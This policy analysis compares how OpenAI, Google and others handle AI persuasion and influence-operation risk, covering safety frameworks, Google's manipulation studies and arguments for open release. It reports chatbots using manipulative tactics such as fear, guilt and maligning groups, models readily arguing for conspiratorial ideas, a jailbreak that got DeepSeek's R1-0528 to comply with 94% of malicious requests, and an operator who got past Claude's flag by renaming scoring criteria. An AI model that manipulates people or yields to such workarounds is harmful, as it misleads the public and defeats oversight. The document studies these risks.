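Finally, OpenAI publishes reports on some of the operations it has disrupted. Other investigators can use the details to find accounts that OpenAI missed, although operators can also learn how it caught them. The reports cover only operations that somebody detected, and they don't show what share of all operations that is. The fact that most operations reported so far reached few real readers is therefore weaker evidence for this approach than it appears.

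OpenAI sets a stricter standard for monitoring that guards against a tracked risk. The 2025 framework requires the company to decide how it will measure each safeguard and how well the safeguard must perform. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, then reviews the results. The framework requires none of this for influence operations. The governance framework requires a written justification that systemic risks are acceptable, but it has no tiers for manipulation and so no level against which to judge that risk. When OpenAI moved persuasion out of the 2025 framework, it therefore removed a check on the safeguards as well as a test of the model.

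### The clause on rivals

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a system with high or critical capability in a tracked category and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must meet four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system.
- It must judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
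- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this claim.

Two critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn saw the clause as evidence of a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said the race was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone".

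The fourth condition partly answers them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally capable system with safeguards of 3. OpenAI could go down to 4, but not to 3. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's 4 as a reason to go lower, because 4 is stricter than 3. Two developers that both obeyed the clause therefore could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But the least careful developer could still influence the rest. A third developer with safeguards of 1, for example, could give both a reason to fall to 2.

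The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because the more harm a reckless rival has already made possible, the less OpenAI adds by relaxing its own safeguards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The clause applies only to tracked categories, so it no longer covers persuasion. This leaves the safeguards against propaganda with less protection, because OpenAI can weaken them without meeting the clause's conditions. If a rival stopped looking for influence operations and OpenAI wanted to save money by doing less itself, the framework would not require OpenAI to confirm that the rival had stopped, stay ahead of it or announce the change. Outsiders might also miss a cut to the team of investigators, which is less visible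 than a new rule in the Model Spec.

### Objections to dropping persuasion

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded an organisation to fight manipulated media, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. OpenAI can reply that it still studies persuasion and investigates misuse, and that laboratory tests don't predict harm any better because models are more persuasive. OpenAI does have a financial incentive to make the change, although Etzioni's suspicion isn't evidence that this was its motive. A high score before release could delay a product, whereas an investigation afterwards usually loses the company only a few customers it doesn't want.

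Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings who works on AI ethics, objected that OpenAI had ignored context. Persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't clearly favour testing before release, since a single test score based on average adults wouldn't show these differences. Monitoring has a similar weakness when the target never uses the model, because the developer sees the propagandist's requests but not who reads the result.

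Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting close to posing them. OpenAI's models had reached the highest level at which its old rules let it release them freely. The company could argue that the next level, a model as persuasive as a national political leader, was still a long way off, but in that case keeping the category would have been little burden.

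In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz disputes the idea that society can repair the harm later. People who have been persuaded may not want it repaired, and may resist anyone who tries. A model at the old critical level could presumably also convince its users that it was not dangerous. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI and society can handle medium-level persuasion by other means, but does not think society could respond well enough to cope with persuasion at the critical level.

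The objection is weak when applied to today's influence operations, which usually leave plenty of unpersuaded people to expose them, but much stronger when applied to a model that could convince nearly anyone. A developer could police ordinary propaganda after release and still test each new model for a large jump in persuasive power, so the two positions are partly compatible. OpenAI's reasons for preferring monitoring explain why such a test should not be the main defence, but not why the company no longer needs one as a warning.

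### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Its reasons concerned hacking and control. An unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, appeared to be approaching the critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises a framework that combines monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. The document mentions neither persuasion nor the clause on rivals.

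OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. Its *Path to Astra*, which classified Astra as critical on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 framework. As far as the public record shows, the framework still excludes persuasion and contains the clause on rivals.

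## The view that manipulative capability should be tested before release

In September 2025, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Harmful manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses, rather than by using facts and reasons.

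The case for testing before release is that a developer can still delay a model or add safeguards at that point. Unlike monitoring, experiments can also show whether a model changes people's minds, because researchers can compare people who talked to it with similar people who didn't.

### The threshold

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if its conversations with people could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this would plausibly lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The definition contains no numbers, so Google's staff must judge what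 counts as substantial or severe.

Google calls this level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and says it may change the level substantially. Version 3.1 also has a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such tier for manipulation, so the framework would not require extra safeguards for a model that could do moderate damage to public debate.

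Each level comes with a recommendation on how well to protect the model's weights from theft. For manipulation, Google recommends "security level 2+", which is level 2 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND plus defences against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The added defences include background checks, simulated attacks and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends the same level for weapons and cyberattacks (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*), and higher levels for models that speed up or automate AI research.

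Google does not ask for stricter security because it believes that manipulation does harm slowly and that society has workable defences against large-scale misuse, so the added protection would not justify holding back innovation. These reasons are more convincing for misuse through an ordinary account, which Google can close, than for theft, since Google can't recall a stolen copy of the model. Governments run many influence operations, and the extra measures in level 2+ are not designed to stop them.

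### From early-warning test to release

The framework describes a sequence of steps for a new frontier model:

1. Staff work out how a model could cause severe harm and which abilities it would need to do so.
2. Before the first release outside the company, they run early-warning evaluations. For manipulation, these include experiments on people.
3. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which should warn them if the model might reach the critical level before they next assess it.
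4. If the model reaches the alert threshold, they study how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. They usually add safeguards, but if they judge the model to be far from the critical level, they may change the alert threshold instead.
5. If the model reaches the critical level, they develop safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, account bans and identity checks, and test whether attackers can get around them. They also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
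6. An internal governance body decides whether to accept that risk. Google releases the model outside the company only if it does.

If a model doesn't reach the critical level, Google considers it acceptable for release without the last two steps. If staff can't rule out that it has reached the level, they treat it as if it had.

Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version of a model needs a new assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the case for accepting the earlier one. Google can also accept weaker protection of the weights if it decides that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Google makes the decision itself, though outside experts may advise it at several points.

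### The manipulation studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind Google's test. It reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK (3,590), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). In each country, one study concerned public policy, one finance and one health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. One group read cards with arguments that favoured one side. A second group chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over but instructions not to deceive them or invent information. A third group chatted with a version that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view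 again and had a chance to act on it.

In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and one with fewer risks, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

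Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. In the finance studies, 316 people strengthened their original preference after talking to the manipulative version of the chatbot and 328 did not (odds of 0.96). Among those who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not (odds of 0.20). The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 4.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards.

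| Outcome and version of the chatbot | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view: manipulative | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
| Strengthened their view: goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Changed sides: manipulative | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Changed sides: goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice: manipulative | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
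| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice: goal only | 1.25 | 1.16* | 1.05* |
| Committed money: manipulative | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |
| Committed money: goal only | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |

*An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.*

The policy studies come closest to political propaganda. Among people who began on the other side, 46% switched after talking to the version that was only given a goal, compared with 31% of those who read cards. The effect on behaviour was smaller. About 40% signed a petition after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 34% after reading cards, and 15% donated, compared with 12%. The researchers measured these effects straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the new opinions lasted.

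Results in one subject did not predict results in another. The chatbot had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where the goal-only version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. A developer that had tested only the health subject, supplements, would have concluded that its model was barely persuasive.

The high ratio for finance is due more to weak cards than to an unusually powerful chatbot. The cards strengthened the views of 17% of readers in finance and 58% in health, while the manipulative chatbot strengthened the views of 49% of people in finance and 59% in health. In finance, however, the chatbot was also better than the cards at getting people to change sides (65% against 35%).

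Akbulut and colleagues offer some explanations. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical topics. In finance, participants may have benefited from being able to discuss technical details.

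Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons between India and the two Western countries. Indian participants were more willing to act or commit money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A developer therefore can't assume that a test in Britain will show what its model could do in an Indian election.

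### Efficacy and propensity

Google's researchers measure efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs and behaviour change after they talk to the model, and propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming or maligning other groups, sowing doubt about a person's sources of information, and sowing doubt about their own perception.

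A language model searched the policy conversations for these tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of the manipulative version's responses and 8.8% of the goal-only version's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in the policy studies. Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since people changed their beliefs less often in conversations that included them. People changed their beliefs more often in conversations that maligned other groups or sowed doubt about people's surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested, so the results are tentative and need further study.

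A developer therefore can't replace experiments on people with an automated count of manipulative phrases. The count is also unreliable in difficult cases. The model doing the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

The efficacy score doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy". In the policy studies, a model instructed not to deceive people was about as effective as one instructed to manipulate them, so a safeguard that removed every manipulative tactic might leave a propagandist with a tool that works nearly as well.

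### What Google has reported about its models

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for manipulation and was not near the alert threshold. In an experiment with 610 people in the UK, the model did better than cards on most measures but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than 2.5 Pro, but Google found no sign that this made it more effective. Outside testers ran about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses.

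This is reasonable evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was not a large step up from the previous model. It is harder to judge how far the model was from being dangerous, because Google did not say what result would have triggered an alert. At release, Google had also published results only for the UK, and the paper showing how much results vary by country and subject came out four months later.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devoted about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, including an assessment against the critical level and independent external tests. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse covers tests for cyberattacks and weapons, but not for manipulation. A month later, Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented as a lower-cost option for complex coding and analysis.

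A model's willingness to help is separate from its ability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful or conspiratorial ideas when asked. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several rivals nearly always tried when the topic was controversial or conspiratorial, and less often when it was plainly harmful. In the later round, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse. Google's framework doesn't require the company to fix this in a model below the critical level, although its other policies might.

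### The marginal-risk test

If a model reaches the critical level, Google may consider what rivals have already released. It regards a release as less likely to add much risk if another company's public model has reached the same level and has weaker safeguards. The other four considerations are how well Google's own safeguards work, how likely and harmful misuse would be, how widely Google will release the model, and how often people have attempted such misuse before.

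Google decides whether a model has reached the critical level by comparing it with a world without generative AI, but it can justify releasing the model by comparing it with what rivals already offer.

Suppose 100 propagandists each try to misuse a rival's model, and 80 succeed while 20 are blocked. If they had only Google's new model, 40 of the 100 would succeed. If the 20 who were blocked try Google's model, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 40% of them, or 8, will succeed. Releasing Google's model therefore allows 8 more propagandists to succeed if the rival's model is already available, and 40 more if it isn't.

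The figure of 8 depends on how the safeguards overlap. The release adds no successful attempts if Google's model blocks all 20 people the rival blocks, and 20 if it lets them all through. Propagandists who already succeed with the rival's model might also switch to Google's because it is more persuasive, and a count of successful attempts would not measure the extra harm.

The test can be defended on the grounds that it measures the difference a release makes. If Google withheld the model in this example, it would prevent 8 successful attempts, but the other 80 would still succeed and everyone else would lose a useful product. Google argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. A release might also reduce misuse if propagandists give up easily. If half of them tried only Google's model and the other half tried only the rival's, 20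 would succeed with Google's and 40 with the rival's, a total of 60 instead of 80.

The danger is that each developer's model becomes part of the other's baseline. Suppose developers A and B both start with safeguards that let through 20 of every 100 attempts. Each is willing to relax its safeguards whenever doing so adds fewer than 10 successes to what propagandists can already achieve by trying both models.

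| Change | A lets through | B lets through | Succeed with at least one model | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20 | 36 | |
| A relaxes | 30 | 20 | 44 | 8 |
| B relaxes | 30 | 30 | 51 | 7 |
| A relaxes again | 40 | 30 | 58 | 7 |
| B relaxes again | 40 | 40 | 64 | 6 |
| A relaxes again | 50 | 40 | 70 | 6 |
| B relaxes again | 50 | 50 | 75 | 5 |

Every change passes the test, but the number of successful attempts more than doubles. The test also becomes easier to pass as protection gets worse, because fewer blocked users remain for the next change to let through.

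Google's wording offers some protection against this, because its example is a rival with weaker safeguards than Google's. If A and B both treated that as a strict condition and knew each other's exact failure rates, A could not make the first change, because that would leave it laxer than B. But developers can only estimate how well a rival's safeguards work. Suppose each thinks the other lets through 10 more attempts than it does, and tries to stay 5 below that estimate. A believes B lets through 30 and relaxes to 25. B then believes A lets through 35 and relaxes to 30, and standards keep falling even though each developer is trying to be stricter than the other.

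A fixed baseline would prevent this. If both developers had to compare every change with the original 36 successes, they would have to stop after the first change. Developers could also repeat the comparison when a rival improves. If the rival in the earlier example tightened its safeguards until only 10 attempts succeeded, Google's model would add 36 successes instead of 8. Google says it may update its assessments after release, but it doesn't promise to do so when a competitor becomes more careful.

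### What the threshold leaves out

The manipulation threshold concerns people's interactions with the model, so it could cover a chatbot that poses as a local voter and argues with people one at a time. It doesn't cover a model that writes ten thousand comments for human operators to post, or one that fakes a recording of a candidate, because the audience never talks to the model.

Akbulut and colleagues did not assess the use of models to produce material for influence campaigns. They tested only text conversations between one person and one chatbot, and say that this only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or whole societies. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next, and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

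Some other developers also test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation under the company's own framework, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory lists persuasion and manipulation as one of seven serious risk areas in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation. But Anthropic's framework has no threshold for it, and OpenAI's has had none since April 2025. Among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only Google has a safety framework that could delay a model's release because of its ability to manipulate people.

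## The view that fast and open release serves the public and national security

Some people think that delaying a model because it could produce propaganda usually does more harm than good. They argue that restrictions burden honest speakers, leave society unprepared and help China. A developer can release a model quickly without releasing it openly, and vice versa. Some supporters mainly want speed, so that the public gets a model soon after its developer finishes it. Others want openness, so that people can download the weights.

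### Openness and free expression

The abilities that a propagandist wants are also useful to a comedian imitating a minister, a reporter translating leaked documents, or a council candidate who can't afford a speechwriter. Restricting AI hurts poor campaigns much more than rich ones, which can hire people to do this work. If only a few companies have good models, their staff decide for everyone which political requests to refuse, as OpenAI did when it tried to screen political prompts out of DALL·E 2. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to this kind of private decision over GPT-2.

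JD Vance, the US vice-president, made a free-speech case to world leaders at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Fox News reported that he trusted Americans to form their own opinions and exchange them in an "open marketplace of ideas". R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* (2025) for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommended deleting references to misinformation from the federal government's guide to managing AI risks.

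Advocates of open weights add that users shouldn't have to depend on one supplier. The administration argued in the Action Plan that start-ups can use open models flexibly, and that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data they can't send to a closed provider. A newspaper in a repressive country has similar reasons to want its own copy of a model, since no company can cut off its access.

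Critics can answer that influence operations deceive people about who is speaking, whatever opinion they promote. A developer can therefore ban a customer from running forty false personas without deciding what people may say about immigration. False personas also damage free expression, because a few operators can drown out real people.

A novelist or an honest campaign might make the same request as a Russian influence operator. To tell them apart, the developer must monitor what its users write about politics, which may discourage people who have good reason to fear surveillance from using the model. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues more generally that developers can't easily restrict harmful capabilities without affecting beneficial ones.

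Protecting satire is a good reason to oppose a filter that blocks political subjects, but a weaker reason to oppose a check on voice cloning. Without judging the message, a developer can ask for proof that the owner of a voice has consented. Some satirists could no longer use a perfect imitation of a politician's voice, but they could still use an obvious impression.

The administration also recommended that the federal government buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A company that wants federal contracts would then have a reason to fit its political answers to the government's idea of objectivity. The US Constitution limits how far the government can regulate speech, but a purchasing rule could still influence what millions of people read.

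### Defence through exposure

A second argument is that people will eventually have to live with these tools and will cope better if they start early. Researchers who can use a tool can find its weaknesses and build detectors. Someone who has cloned their own voice may be slower to believe a strange recording of a candidate. Hugh Zhang made this argument about GPT-2, comparing it to Photoshop.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences that don't rely only on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them, and they call resilience the most neglected of these. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their argument supports preparing society for capable models,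 but doesn't imply that a company should release any particular one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

Resilience against propaganda could mean that an election office confirms unusual instructions by telephone, or that a newsroom can examine a suspicious recording within an hour. Such defences work whether the fake came from an American product, a leaked model or a Chinese one, while a release decision affects only one developer's model.

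Restrictions can also hinder the people who build these defences. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes an anonymous open-source security researcher who uses frontier models to track how persuasion and other abilities are developing. The researcher fears that, as Chinese models improve, limits on access to American ones will make it harder for defenders to anticipate what comes next.

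Laboratory tests can miss problems that appear in use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The example supports learning from real use, but also caution. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

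The main objection is that researchers can study a tool before its public release. Suppose a developer has finished a voice-cloning tool and expects a rival to release an equivalent one in six months. Once the public has either tool, misuse does 10 points of harm a month without a detector and 4 with one. Researchers need eight months with either tool to build a detector that works on both. The table gives the harm over 20 months.

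| What the developer does now | Months of misuse without a detector | Months of misuse with a detector | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the tool to everyone | 8 | 12 | 128 |
| Gives it only to researchers | 2 | 12 | 68 |
| Gives it to nobody | 8 | 6 | 104 |

Giving the tool only to researchers works best because they start work before the propagandists do. Releasing it to everyone works worst because the public suffers six extra months of misuse and the detector is ready no sooner than it would be with restricted access.

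Supporters of wide release can reply that a few chosen testers won't think of everything, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports them. If wide use revealed enough for researchers to finish the detector in three months, the total harm from releasing to everyone would fall to 98. That is less harm than if nobody had the tool, but still more than if only researchers had it. To be the best option, wide release would need some further benefit, such as making the public harder to fool.

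However, people who learn that any recording might be fake can also dismiss a real one, and a politician caught on tape can encourage them to do so. Some defences also don't require a wide release. For example, the administration's Action Plan recommends that officials consider turning an existing government evaluation of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) into a formal guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark, mainly to help courts deal with fabricated evidence.

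### National advantage

If developers in democracies hold back, some of their customers will choose Chinese models instead. China would then gain revenue and influence over technical standards. It could also gain political influence without running a covert operation, if people around the world relied on chatbots that repeated its government's positions. Because of this possibility, the administration recommended that officials test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

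The Trump administration sees open models as one way to compete. It argued in the Action Plan that they could become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". Clément Delangue, head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, wrote in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* (2025) that the White House had turned a technical topic into a key strategy for beating China. A federal telecommunications agency had already taken a positive view of open models under President Biden, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* (2025).

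### The US administration's position in 2025 and 2026

In Paris, Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, 2025). Five months later, the Action Plan left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", while asking the government to create a supportive environment for open models. In December, Trump declared in the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) that American leadership in AI would promote national security, economic security and "dominance across many domains".

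The administration became more involved in releases in 2026, mainly because of cyberattacks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but withdrew it because he worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. On 2 June he signed a similar order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its opening lines, Trump attributed America's lead to its talented industry and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

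The order nevertheless asked officials to design a voluntary review. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order also stated that nothing in the section on this review authorised mandatory licensing. Cameron (2026) treated the order as a major change of direction in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

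In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate who received early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models. The companies had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official replied that the administration did not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the arrangement amounted to licensing in practice.

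Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September Vice-President Vance still praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

These events weaken the claim that national leadership requires immediate release, since the administration itself asks for a delay when it fears cyberattacks. It has not extended this caution to propaganda. The June order bases the threshold for review on advanced cyber capabilities, so a model very good at persuasion but poor at hacking would not meet it.

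### Anthropic's case for a wider lead

Anthropic also fears that China will catch up but favors a different response. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments could use it for repression, hacking and war. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, Axios reported.

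Anthropic would widen America's lead mainly by slowing Chinese developers. It says they depend on American chips, which they smuggle into China or use through data centres abroad. It adds that they also depend on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. It wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a law making clear that distilling American models without permission is illegal. It also supports the administration's efforts to export American AI.

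Anthropic argues that a close race between American and Chinese developers would make safety harder, because both sides would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments would be more reluctant to regulate them. It also points to weak safeguards in Chinese models. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, so users can remove whatever safeguards exist.

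Even with a longer lead over China, Anthropic would still compete with OpenAI and Google, and each company could spend the extra months on new products instead of safeguards. Anthropic's best reply is that a government less afraid of China might be more willing to impose binding rules on all the American companies at once, but the lead would help only if the government then did so. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

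### Deepfakes, voice tools and foreign operators

A country can lead in general capability without releasing every tool its developers can build. Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, yet the company's own paper cites a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the model's arrival to facing a Gatling gun while "still sharpening our swords". None of the paper's proposals depends on releasing deepfake or voice-cloning tools.

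Supporters of fast release can reply that customers often buy several abilities together. A film studio in Jakarta that needs dubbing might choose a Chinese supplier and then use its other models. But an American developer could win that customer with a dubbing tool that requires the actors' consent. The reply is much stronger for text, because a model uses the same abilities to translate, explain and argue for honest and dishonest users. A developer can leave out voice cloning and still sell a general model, but it can't remove the ability to write persuasively without making the model worse at ordinary work.

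Wide release also equips foreign operators. Iranian state propagandists have already used Claude. In Paris, Vice-President Vance said that some authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to "create propaganda", and he promised to block such efforts (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some members of the administration worried about China benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

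Supporters of fast and open release usually reply that these operators can use Chinese models anyway, as did the people behind the networks of AI agents that the New York Times reported. How much an American release helps them then depends partly on how far the best downloadable models lag behind it. It also depends on whether the released model is hosted or downloadable, since a developer can ban an operator who uses a hosted model but not one who has downloaded the weights.

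The national-security case for releasing a hosted model quickly is therefore stronger than the case for publishing its weights. The open-model recommendations in the administration's Action Plan cover computing power, research access and adoption by smaller businesses. They do not include testing a model's usefulness to propagandists before its weights are published.

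## How much released models add to real influence operations

The four views disagree partly about the factual question of how much a released model adds to what propagandists could already do. Uplift is researchers' term for the gain in speed, scale or quality that a malicious user gets from a model. There is good evidence of uplift in producing propaganda, but the evidence on persuading and reaching people is more mixed.

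### Production

Most of the evidence on production comes from the companies' own investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a sham research institute. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarise OpenAI's October report.

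Both companies rate reach on the six-point Breakout Scale. The table gives eight of the cases.

| Who ran it | What they used the model for | Output | Reach (1–6) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts and staff appraisals | Daily content for a local radio station | 4 | Anthropic |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Writing and rewriting news stories | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites | 2 | Anthropic |
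| A platform linked to an Istanbul technology company | Software to profile Malaysian voters and run fake accounts | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site | 2 | Anthropic |
| One person in Bangladesh | Inventing news in batches | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 | Anthropic |
| A private Chinese company, probably working for provincial governments | Comments and images blaming data centres for electricity prices | Posts on X by fake Americans | 1 | OpenAI |
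| Operators in Russia | Posts promoting the sham institute | Posts on five platforms | 3 (low end) | OpenAI |
| Operators in Russia, targeting Latin America | Mainly reports to their superiors | A front think tank and planted stories | 5 | Johnson |
| Operators in Iran, probably working for hire | Polishing articles, pitching them to editors, writing comments | Almost 100 articles under seven false names | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Bot Mutiny |

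Scale is the most obvious gain. The person in Bangladesh wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and the output Anthropic found would have taken about 100 such requests. A second program queued the finished videos for YouTube. LKM's sites averaged about 127 articles each. The agency had Claude rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences.

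Influence operations also use models for office work. The coordinator in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, to score employees' articles, and to recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the coordinator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and kept using them.

Better language can also help an operation get its articles published. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says AI helped the Iranian operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the operation's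 invented authors.

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. That is the right comparison, but it requires knowing what the same people would have done without a model. For the influence operations, Anthropic mostly counts output and estimates, plausibly but without measurement, how many staff the work would otherwise have needed.

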